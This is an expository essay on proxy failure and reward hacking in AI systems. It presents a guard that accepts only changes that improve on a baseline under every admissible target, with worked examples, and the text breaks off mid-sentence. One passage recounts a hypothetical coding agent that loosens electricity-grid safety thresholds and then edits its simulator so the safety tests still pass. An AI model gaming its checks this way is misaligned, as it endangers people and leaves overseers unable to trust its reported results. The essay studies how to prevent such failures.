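# Acting only on improvements that hold for every possible target: a guard against proxy failure

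## Why optimizing a proxy can fail, and the proposed guard

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare, and AI developers train their systems on a numerical reward that approximates what people want from them. The target is what the designer wants but cannot fully measure or write down. Moderate use of a reasonable proxy often does some good, but optimizing it, which means continuing to push it as high as it will go, can harm the target. The target may rise with the proxy for a while, then level off, then fall.

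Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, the usual term is reward hacking. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, use the broader term proxy failure for a pattern they find in government, evolution and artificial intelligence.

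Definitions of proxy failure differ in strength. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and separates four mechanisms. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for measurement noise. Extreme values of the proxy may lie outside the region where anyone observed the relationship. Intervening on the proxy can cut its causal link to the goal. Other agents, with goals of their own, can game the measure. None of these mechanisms has to harm the target, which can stay the same while the proxy keeps rising. A narrower definition, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits to Skalse and colleagues, requires that optimizing the proxy lower expected performance on the true objective. Proxy failure in this narrower sense is the harm to prevent.

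One proposed guard is to let the agent make only changes that are improvements under every target the proxy might plausibly represent. Versions of this idea appear in decision theory, economics, statistics and machine learning.

### A school that has to raise its test scores

The No Child Left Behind Act put American schools under pressure to raise test scores starting in the 2002–2003 school year. Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, compared states that had no such accountability system before the law with states that already had one. Total teaching time in the core subjects did not change, but schools moved time from science and social studies to reading, which the tests covered. It is less clear whether pupils ended up worse educated overall. Earlier work by Dee and Jacob had found gains in fourth-grade mathematics under the law,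 but no sign of gains in fourth-grade reading. Someone who cares mostly about mathematics might therefore accept a loss of science teaching that someone who cares about science would reject.

A different way to raise scores is to give glasses to pupils who cannot see the blackboard. *The impact of spectacle correction on the well-being of children* (Pirindhavellie, Yong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies of children with uncorrected vision. Three trials in rural China found gains in mathematics of 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations, and another trial found better quality of life.

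The baseline is the state or policy that a change is compared with, here the school as it runs now. The admissible targets are the things the proxy might stand for, given what is known, such as mastery of the tested subjects, knowledge across all subjects, or the pupils' well-being. A dominating improvement is a change that is at least as good as the baseline under every admissible target and better under at least one. Glasses look like a good candidate, but moving time from science to reading does not qualify, since it makes things worse under any target that gives science enough weight.

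Even glasses may not pass, though. The review's evidence on mental health comes from a single trial of 2,851 short-sighted pupils in 252 Chinese primary schools, reported in *The Effect of Providing Free Eyeglasses on Children’s Mental Health Outcomes* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2018). On average, there was a small reduction in physical anxiety and no significant change in learning anxiety or the overall mental health score. But learning anxiety rose among pupils who studied little outside school, possibly because classmates teased them. The programme probably passes if the admissible targets include only the average pupil's well-being. If they also include the well-being of each group of pupils separately, it fails as it stands, and the school would have to do something about the teasing first.

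### Why omitted features sink to the floor

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem with simple mathematics. The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, and each feature has a minimum value. Resources are limited, and raising any feature uses more of them, so the agent can only reach states that stay within the limit. True utility, the target here, also rises with every feature. The agent maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the features.

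Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate proxy failure with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' finite attention, the sum of the squares of these four values cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the optimization, true utility rose at first, flattened, and then dropped quickly. Every pair of features they tried as the proxy led to the same eventual loss.

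A short theorem explains the curve. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor in that state. Suppose instead that a state maximizes the proxy while some omitted feature is above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly would free some budget without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. The agent could then use the freed budget to increase a feature that does count toward the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have maximized it.

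The proof doesn't use the target, so it can't show by itself that the final state is bad. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example where it isn't. In the example, x and y can't fall below zero, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximizing y drives x to zero, as the theorem requires, and ends at (0, 5), which is also the state with the highest true utility.

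### A worked example, with and without the guard

Another of Neth's examples does show harm. There are two features, x and y, perhaps happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the floors are zero, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each additional unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the last, so balanced states are the efficient ones. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, where each term equals 10, and its value is about 6.64.

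Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6. This uses 8 + 8 = 16 of the budget of 20. The agent raises x, first with the unused budget and then by lowering y. It stops when y is zero and 2^x = 19, at about (4.25, 0). The proxy has gone up by 1.25, and true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25.

The same failure can occur when the proxy includes y. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every feature and get only the exchange rate between them wrong. They prove that for any state on the efficient frontier (where no feature can rise unless another falls), optimizing some proxy of this kind leads to that state, however little people value it. In Neth's example, a proxy of 4x + y leads to (4, 2), which is worth 6, the same as the start. Any proxy that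 gives x more relative weight leads to a state worth less than 6, and 19x + y leads to (4.25, 0), the same point the agent reaches when the proxy omits y.

Now suppose the agent starts at (3, 3) and cannot make any change that lowers x or y. Since neither term of x + y can fall, the sum cannot fall either, and the loss of 1.75 becomes impossible. The agent can still keep maximizing x while holding y at 3 or above, which takes it to about (3.58, 3), where the sum is 6.58. It can also move to the optimum at (3.32, 3.32), because that state is higher than the start in both features. The rule does not determine which of these it picks, so choosing among permitted changes requires some further principle.

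If the admissible targets are all those that rise strictly with both x and y, the guard forbids any loss in either feature. A state that is at least as high in every feature and higher in one is better under every such target, as Cross and colleagues note. Conversely, a change that lowers either feature is worse under at least one of these targets. For example, a change that adds 1 to x and takes 0.1 from y is a loss of 1 under the target x + 20y, so the guard rejects it. If the designer knew that y never matters more than five times as much as x, that target would be ruled out and the same change would pass. The guard therefore allows fewer changes when the designer knows less about the target.

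Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a similar method, in which the agent keeps every omitted feature exactly constant. They show that if the proxy matches true utility with those features frozen, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. From (3, 3), this method also leads to (3.58, 3), but it can't reach the optimum because that requires raising y. They also concede that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. The guard shares part of this difficulty, because it lets y rise but still requires some assurance that y has not dropped.

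### When does maximizing the proxy do harm?

The theorem about omitted features leaves a gap, and the two accounts of proxy failure fill it differently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of all states that are within budget and worth at least that much is closed and bounded, ignoring the floors. Roughly, if the world is pushed far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the budget or becomes bad. They prove that the condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to any given level, provided the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

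Neth's first objection is to the proviso. If the world in the same example starts at (2, 2), its initial value is 4. Compactness still holds, since it doesn't depend on the starting point. Maximizing x again ends at (4.25, 0), which is worth 4.25, so the agent has made things slightly better. This happens because the floor at y = 0 keeps y from falling further. Compactness is therefore too weak to guarantee a loss in the world as it is, with its existing floors.

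His second objection is that Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Every state has utility above any level set below that limit, so the collection for such a level includes all the states that the resource constraint allows, and this region has no lower boundary if the floors are ignored. But proxy failure can occur even when utility has a lower limit. Neth applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) to x + y, which keeps all values between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The agent still goes to the same corner and does the same kind of damage, even though Compactness fails.

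Neth replaces it with two conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy sends all omitted features to their floors, so when Minimal Balance holds, the agent misses the best state. This doesn't imply that anyone ends up worse off than before. For example, Minimal Balance holds when the starting state is (2, 2), but maximizing x is still better than doing nothing.

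Actual Balance is the stronger condition, and the one that implies a loss relative to the status quo. It holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. The loss follows because the agent ends in a state where the feature is at its floor. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it does not hold at (2, 2).

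| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Minimal Balance | holds | holds |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails |
| End after maximizing x freely | (4.25, 0), worth 4.25 | (4.25, 0), worth 4.25 |
| End after maximizing x with no loss in y | (3.58, 3), worth 6.58 | (4, 2), worth 6 |

Neth defends Actual Balance on the grounds that the present state of things is usually somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximizes its publication count can perhaps accept slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for minimal significance. This is plausible for institutions that already work tolerably well, but less so where the starting point is poor, as (2, 2) is. The condition also concerns only where the optimization ends, not how soon the decline begins, which matters for the rival remedy of stopping early.

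Another advantage of Actual Balance over Compactness is that it depends only on how true utility ranks states. The utility numbers can change as long as the order stays the same, and Neth adds that the order need not be complete. The guard needs no more than this, because it only checks whether the new state is at least as good as the old one under each target. The designer also doesn't have to find out whether Actual Balance holds before using the guard. In the table, the restricted agent comes out ahead from both starting points.

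### The rule as a procedure

Written out, the guard has four steps.

1. List the admissible targets, that is, everything the proxy might stand for given what is known.
2. Fix a baseline, such as the status quo or an existing policy that people trust.
3. Compare the proposed change with the baseline under each admissible target separately.
4. Make the change if it is a dominating improvement. Otherwise stay with the baseline.

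A change a passes against a baseline b if u(a) ≥ u(b) for every admissible target u, with strict inequality for at least one. If a does not pass, the inertia rule is to keep b. Almost by definition, a passing change cannot make the real target worse if that target is among the admissible targets and the comparisons are accurate. The difficulty is in meeting those two conditions.

The comparison in step 3 uses the same target on both sides. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) makes the same kind of comparison for sequential decisions, although there the reward is known and the uncertainty is about how the environment responds to actions. For each model of the environment consistent with the data, the method subtracts the baseline policy's return from the new policy's return. It then looks for the policy whose smallest difference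 is as large as possible. The baseline's own difference is always zero, so the best policy's smallest difference is never negative. A cruder test would compare the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, but with enough uncertainty even the baseline would fail that test when compared with itself.

More reading at the expense of science is better than the old timetable under some admissible targets and worse under others, so neither option ranks above the other. Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked are called incomplete. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a counterpart in game theory, in which a principal chooses which game other agents will play without knowing how they will play it. One game is a safe improvement on another if the principal does at least as well with it however that uncertainty resolves. The principal's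 preferences may also be incomplete, like those of a group that has a definite view only when all its members agree.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also gives a reason to make the baseline the default. It proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for outcomes ends in catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour stays safe. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that did nothing would have left the grid as it was. The designers could patch this failure once they saw it, but there are too many possible failures to list in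 advance.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that an agent who knows the value of one kind of outcome can infer nothing from it about the value of other kinds. Marklund and colleagues also observe that most known cases of reward hacking are benign. Still, the theorem supports a rule that requires each change to be shown better than the status quo, rather than one that tries to list every forbidden act.

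The guard may not prevent proxy failure, since the list of targets may leave out features nobody can measure and the comparisons may be wrong. It is also unclear how much value an agent gives up by following it. An agent that starts Neth's example at (4, 2) has already used the whole budget, 16 + 4 = 20, and can't raise either feature without lowering the other. The rule therefore keeps it there permanently, at a value of 6, even though giving up 0.68 of x would add 1.32 of y.

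## Listing the targets that the proxy might stand for

The obvious response to a faulty proxy is to write a better one. This often helps, but it almost never gives a guarantee. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Let J(π) stand for the total reward an agent can expect from following policy π. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

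J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is really better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

### Why a better proxy is not enough

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans, and the proxy gives every room a value of 1. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. The proxy ranks any two rooms above any single room, and this is correct because the two least valuable rooms, the attic and bedroom, are worth 2.5 together, while the kitchen is worth 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen although they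 are worth less.

This assumes that the robot picks some rooms and cleans them for certain. Suppose it can also act at random, and the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2 again. Cleaning the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2. A gamble with a 60% chance of cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, and a 40% chance of cleaning nothing, scores 1.2 on the proxy and is worth 1.5. The gamble scores higher than the kitchen on the proxy but is worth less, so allowing random actions has made an unhackable pair hackable.

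The same thing happens in every environment that Skalse and colleagues consider, all of which have finitely many states and actions. They prove that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a trivial reward gives every policy the same value. A trivial proxy is useless, and writing an equivalent one is as hard as writing the true reward.

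The proof depends on the fact that expected reward is linear in visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function increases in one fixed direction, which is the same at every point. Consider a policy that takes every action with some probability. From there the agent can shift its visit counts slightly in any direction that the environment allows. A flat boundary through the point separates the shifts that raise the true reward from those that lower it, and another flat boundary does the same for the proxy. If the boundaries differ, there is a wedge between them in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls. The only way to avoid this is for the boundaries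 to coincide, with both rewards rising on the same side. Because the directions are the same everywhere, the two rewards then agree on every comparison.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies. Both sets still leave room for small shifts in every direction, so the theorem applies to them too.

There is an exception for finite sets of policies, such as the eight possible choices of rooms. Starting from the true reward, a designer can gradually turn its direction until two policies that used to differ first become equal. The new reward has not yet reversed any ranking, so the two rewards are unhackable without being equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. With only two policies they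 always do, and then any two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either the same way or in opposite orders. The exception is of little use to a designer because the construction starts from the true reward.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that the proxy will fail. Skalse and colleagues point out that their definition counts every reversal, however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the requirement too strict to describe a reasonable proxy. How often optimization does harm is an empirical question. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated many small environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimized the proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. That figure depends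 on how they sampled the rewards, but it suggests that many hackable proxies do no harm in practice and that a designer can't count on having a harmless one.

### What a list of targets changes

A single reward function ranks every pair of policies, and by the theorem it will rank some of them backwards. The guard keeps only the comparisons on which all the admissible targets agree and leaves the other pairs unranked. If the true target is on the list, none of the comparisons it keeps can be backwards.

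Suppose the robot's designer knows only that each of the three rooms is worth between 1 and 1.9. Any two rooms are then worth at least 2 together, and the third is worth at most 1.9, so cleaning two rooms is better than cleaning only the third under every possible target. If a room may be worth as much as 3, this no longer holds, because the list then includes a target where the kitchen is worth 3 and the other rooms are worth 1 each.

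The eight possible choices of rooms form 28 pairs. In 19 of these, one choice contains all the rooms of the other plus at least one more, so it is better as long as every room has some value. Three more pairs compare two rooms with the third, and the guard can rank these when the upper limit is 1.9 but not when it is 3. The guard can't rank the remaining six pairs, such as the attic and the bedroom, at either limit.

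The list also sets a stricter test for the gamble. If each room is worth between 1 and 1.9, the attic and bedroom together could be worth as little as 2, and the kitchen as much as 1.9. A gamble on the attic and bedroom is therefore certain to be at least as good as the kitchen only if its chance of success is at least 95%, since 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The proxy alone would accept any chance above 50%.

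All of this depends on having the right list of targets. A designer can write one in several standard ways, each of which requires different knowledge.

### Unknown increasing functions of the proxy

The simplest list contains every target that rises with the proxy p:

{ f(p) : f is increasing }.

This list suits a designer who is sure that more of the proxy is better but does not know how much better. When outcomes are certain, every target on the list ranks them exactly as the proxy does, so the guard adds no caution. The targets can rank options differently only when outcomes are uncertain. For example, an even chance of scoring 0 or 10 has a higher expected value than a certain score of 3 if f(p) = p (5 against 3), but a lower one if f(p) = √p (about 1.58 against 1.73).

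People's choices can supply evidence of this kind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of data reveal about a reward when the data are unlimited. Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour reveal only which is better. In some environments, any increasing transformation of the reward that keeps zero at zero would produce the same comparisons. Comparisons by people who make mistakes can reveal more. If mistakes become rarer in a known way as the gap between two options grows, the rate of mistakes reveals the size of the gap.

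The typical mistake in listing targets is to assume that the target never falls as the proxy rises. The school that moved time from science to reading can raise its test scores while its pupils learn less overall, and no increasing function of the test score describes that loss. A list based on this assumption therefore doesn't protect against features that the proxy omits. It is appropriate only when the proxy already covers everything that matters and the doubt is about scale or attitude to risk.

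### Unknown weights on known features

A designer who can name the things that matter, but not their relative importance, can use the list

{ θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ : θ ∈ Θ },

where each φ is a measurable feature, each θ is its weight, and Θ is the set of weights that the designer cannot rule out. The cleaning robot's list is of this type, with one feature for each room. As with x and y in Neth's example, positive weights alone rule out any loss in a feature, while limits on the exchange rate permit some.

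Listing the targets requires a complete set of features, the direction in which each one is good, and preferably some limits on the weights. The most common error is to leave out a feature. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested the effect of this error in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. In their pandemic simulation, the proxy covers infections, the strictness of restrictions and how abruptly the restrictions change, while the true reward also includes a political cost. In their traffic simulation, the proxy uses vehicle speed and the true reward uses commuting time. They trained one group of agents to do well under the worst weights on the proxy's features, and a second group against a broader set of rewards that assumed no features. When they switched the evaluation to the worst weights on the true reward's features, the first group did worse than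 before, while the second group's performance hardly changed.

However, the agents with the incomplete list did better on the true reward in both simulations, scoring −9.90 against −11.01 in the pandemic task and −675 against −750 in the traffic task. A wrong list can still be close enough to be useful, but the designer then has no guarantee.

### Rewards close to the proxy

Sometimes the designer has no inventory of features and can say only that the proxy is roughly right. One way to make this precise is to treat each reward function as a vector, with one entry for each combination of state and action, and to admit every reward within some angle of the proxy:

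{ R : angle(R, R_proxy) ≤ α }.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between two rewards after projecting out the parts of each that cannot affect how policies compare. An angle of zero then means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For the cleaning robot, the true values 1, 1.5 and 2 are about 15 degrees from the proxy, and 1, 1.5 and 3 are about 25 degrees from it. If the limit on the angle is below about 19 degrees, cleaning the first two rooms is better than cleaning only the third under every admissible target.

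The angle is convenient for testing changes, but evidence for its size is hard to find, because a designer would have to know how far the true reward differs from the proxy across the whole environment, including situations nobody has seen. Designers typically err by choosing α based on how sensible the proxy looks in familiar cases. One serious hazard that the proxy ignores can put the true reward far outside that limit.

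Correlation is easier to estimate, because it refers only to familiar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose proxies that track the target under some distribution of behaviour that they have in mind. In ordinary human driving, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a natural proxy for traffic flow. They define a proxy as r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r > 0, over the states and actions that a baseline policy visits. A designer who has only a lower limit can use the list

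{ R : correlation of R with R_proxy under the baseline ≥ r }.

A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, once you subtract each reward's baseline average and weight each state and action by how often the baseline visits it. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. Unlike Karwowski and colleagues' measure, this one gives no weight to states and actions the baseline never visits, so rewards on the list can differ from the proxy there by any amount. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), cars that maximize average speed might block the on-ramps to a motorway, which ordinary drivers don't do. A list based on correlation includes targets under which blocking the ramps is terrible, so the guard will not allow it.

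To estimate r, Liu, Sun and Zheng propose sampling the baseline's behaviour, measuring the true reward on the sample, and computing a confidence interval. With 100 independent samples and an observed correlation of 0.5, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. This works only if the target can be measured, even if measuring it is hard. People typically err by being too confident in r. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so the real interval is wider, and a modest sample of ordinary behaviour will usually miss rare disasters. If the value of r is sound, Laidlaw and colleagues can also derive a lower limit on how much the true reward improves.

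### Rewards inferred from data

The designer can also let data determine the list, by admitting every reward that would have produced the data observed:

{ R : R is consistent with the data }.

Designers usually list the possible targets by starting with a probability distribution over reward functions and keeping the plausible ones. They may infer the distribution from demonstrations of good behaviour, comparisons between pairs of outcomes, or ratings.

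Unlimited data would not reduce the list to a single reward. Skalse and colleagues show that complete runs of behaviour give no information about the reward for events that no run can reach. Demonstrations by an optimal agent show which actions are best, but two rewards with the same best actions can rank suboptimal policies differently. This ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is to compute the best policy in the same environment, but the guard compares a change with a baseline, and both may be suboptimal.

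Comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined. The standard model of pairwise preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to all rewards does not change the preferences it predicts (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows how this can matter. In a task that ends when the agent succeeds or fails, the constant affects how long the agent should keep going. If the reward for each step is -1, the agent should finish quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, and the agent may then do best by never finishing. Yet people who compare clips of equal length would give the same answers in both cases.

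The gaps grow when the environment changes. Demonstrations may determine only the average reward over the possible consequences of an action. Skalse and colleagues prove that if those consequences have different probabilities where the agent will work, the new average could be anything. They also prove that combining two data sources with different gaps narrows the list, although most sources leave similar gaps within one environment. Data from several environments are therefore more promising than more data from the same one.

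Data on people's behaviour can also mislead, because the designer needs a model of how that behaviour relates to what people want. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their way of pursuing them. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. The designer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

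Those assumptions are never exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, and psychologists have found that people often do neither. Lists inferred from data are therefore typically wrong because the behavioural model is wrong. This is more dangerous than having too little data, because more data can narrow the list to wrong targets and exclude the true one, while making the result look more certain.

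### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the proxy itself, the reward a designer writes down, as evidence about the reward the designer intended. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target location quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with only dirt, grass and the target location. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalize, and drives into it.

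The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be a candidate for the true weights on the features, and let φ_train be the features that the robot would experience, on average, if it followed the stated reward in training. The probability of w given the stated reward is proportional to

P(w) · exp(β w·φ_train) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible the candidate was to begin with, and β measures how competent the designer is. Z(w) sums the same exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written, so giving everything a high value does not by itself make a candidate more probable. The training maps have no lava, so the weight on lava does not affect φ_train or Z(w). The stated reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

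To plan cautiously, the robot then draws a sample of candidate weights and picks the path with the best worst-case result across them. Suppose a route through one square of lava saves two steps, each step costs 1, and the weight on lava could be anything from −10 to 10. Compared with the longer route, the shortcut gains between −8 and 12. Because it could lose 8, the robot takes the longer route.

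The worst case depends on what the robot compares its options with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that if one of two actions has all its features set to zero, the robot will choose the other only if every sampled weight favours it. This is the inertia rule, with the zero action as the baseline. They considered it a defect because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. That objection doesn't apply when the designer deliberately picks a trusted baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the robot's initial state, which makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. The best results came from comparing each path with the average features seen in training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

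The 2017 experiments used small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that took the proxy literally entered lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. This held both when the robot had a direct indicator for lava and when it had only 50 raw measurements for each square and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. When the designer instead defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, all the methods did worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to find a linear reward that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and those labels are not a linear function of the raw measurements.

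The cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would avoid the unfamiliar square even if there were a pot of gold there. The method also needs the true reward, or something near it, to be among the candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the other requirements: a known set of rewards that the designer could have chosen, a model of how the agent behaves under each, and a prior distribution over the true reward.

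Later work tried to reduce these demands. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them as joint evidence about the intended reward. This makes the designer's work easier, and the evidence from several environments narrows the list of possible targets. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that inverse reward design assumes the stated reward already leads to nearly optimal behaviour, and that people find it hard to supply prior distributions. Their method keeps the stated reward and learns a correction to it. People compare the behaviour of an agent trained on the current reward with that of a reference policy, and the method mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy overrates. On benchmarks for reward hacking, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward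 from scratch. But it produces a single repaired reward, so the unhackability theorem applies to it.

### How large should the list be?

A longer list is more likely to contain the true target, but it permits fewer changes. A change must do no harm under every target on the list, so adding a target can rule out more changes and never permits one that was ruled out before. For the cleaning robot, raising the upper limit from 1.9 to 3 reduced the number of ranked pairs from 22 to 19. If a list contains a reward and its exact opposite, it permits only changes that leave that reward unchanged.

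The experiments by Liu, Sun and Zheng give some idea of how sensitive the results are. They trained agents to maximize reward under the worst target in a set where each target's correlation with the proxy is exactly r. A lower r lets the target differ more from the proxy. The baseline gets the same average reward under every target in the set, so the worst-case reward is also the worst-case improvement over the baseline. The table shows results for a simulated tomato-watering task. The last column leaves out states the baseline never visits.

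| Correlation assumed in training | True reward | Worst-case improvement over the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline policy | 5.96 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.34 |
| 0.2 | 7.79 | −0.72 |
| 0.4 | 8.24 | −1.37 |
| 0.6 | 6.65 | −1.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | −1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −5.49 |

Moderate values worked best. Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute the failure at 0.9 to too much trust in the proxy and the failure at 0.1 to too much caution. The second explanation seems incomplete, since an agent that was only cautious would have stayed with the baseline and scored 5.96. Imperfect optimization probably contributed. The last column also suggests this, because copying the baseline would have scored zero there and every trained agent scored less. The guard would have rejected all of these agents, including the ones that were really better than the baseline.

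When nothing is known about r, Liu, Sun and Zheng recommend starting with a moderate value, and their best results across evaluations came from about 0.3 to 0.4. This is risky, because in their pandemic and blood-glucose tasks, agents trained at 0.3 or 0.4 ended up well below the baseline on the true reward, and the best values were 0.7 and 0.8. They avoided the poor values without using the true reward by training agents at each value of r and keeping the value whose agent had the best worst-case return. This gave 0.7 for the pandemic task and 0.9 for the glucose task, and both agents beat the baseline on the true reward.

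A list that is too long makes the agent pass up improvements, but a list that omits the true target removes the guarantee, often without any visible sign. It is therefore safer to start with a long list and shorten it only when there is evidence. Partial evidence can be enough. The robot's owner may be unable to put a value on each room, but can probably say whether the kitchen matters more than the attic and bedroom together. If it doesn't, the designer can remove every target that gives the kitchen more weight than those two rooms combined, and cleaning the attic and bedroom passes the test again.

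## Comparing uncertain outcomes: averages or whole distributions

Reinforcement learning usually compares uncertain outcomes by their averages, so the agent prefers the option with the higher expected proxy score. This comparison is right if the target increases linearly with the proxy, but it can be wrong if the target is any other increasing function of the proxy.

Suppose option A yields a proxy score of 0 or 10 and option B yields 4 or 5, each with even odds. A has the higher average score, 5 against 4.5. But if the target equals the proxy up to 5 and stays at 5 for any higher score, A is worth 2.5 on average and B is worth 4.5. A is better on average only if the target keeps rising until the proxy is above 9.

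The error can be much larger than this. Suppose one option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 10,000 and otherwise scores 0. Its average is 10, which beats a guaranteed score of 9. But if the target equals the score up to 5 and then stops rising, the gamble is worth 0.005 on average and the guaranteed score is worth 5. A higher average therefore guarantees very little when the designer doesn't know the shape of the target. To find comparisons that hold for every shape, the designer has to look at the whole distribution of scores.

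### Three kinds of dominance

The strictest comparison is statewise dominance. Option X statewise dominates option Y if X does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

One option can be clearly better than another without meeting this standard. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the example of two tickets on a fair coin toss. One pays $1 for heads and the other pays $2 for tails, and a losing ticket pays nothing. The tails ticket does not statewise dominate the heads ticket, because it pays less if the coin lands heads. But both tickets have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, and only the tails ticket can pay $2.

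The tails ticket has first-order dominance. X first-order dominates Y if

P(X ≥ t) ≥ P(Y ≥ t) for every threshold t,

with strict inequality for at least one t. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, start instead from targets. In their definition, X first-order dominates Y if the two distributions differ and

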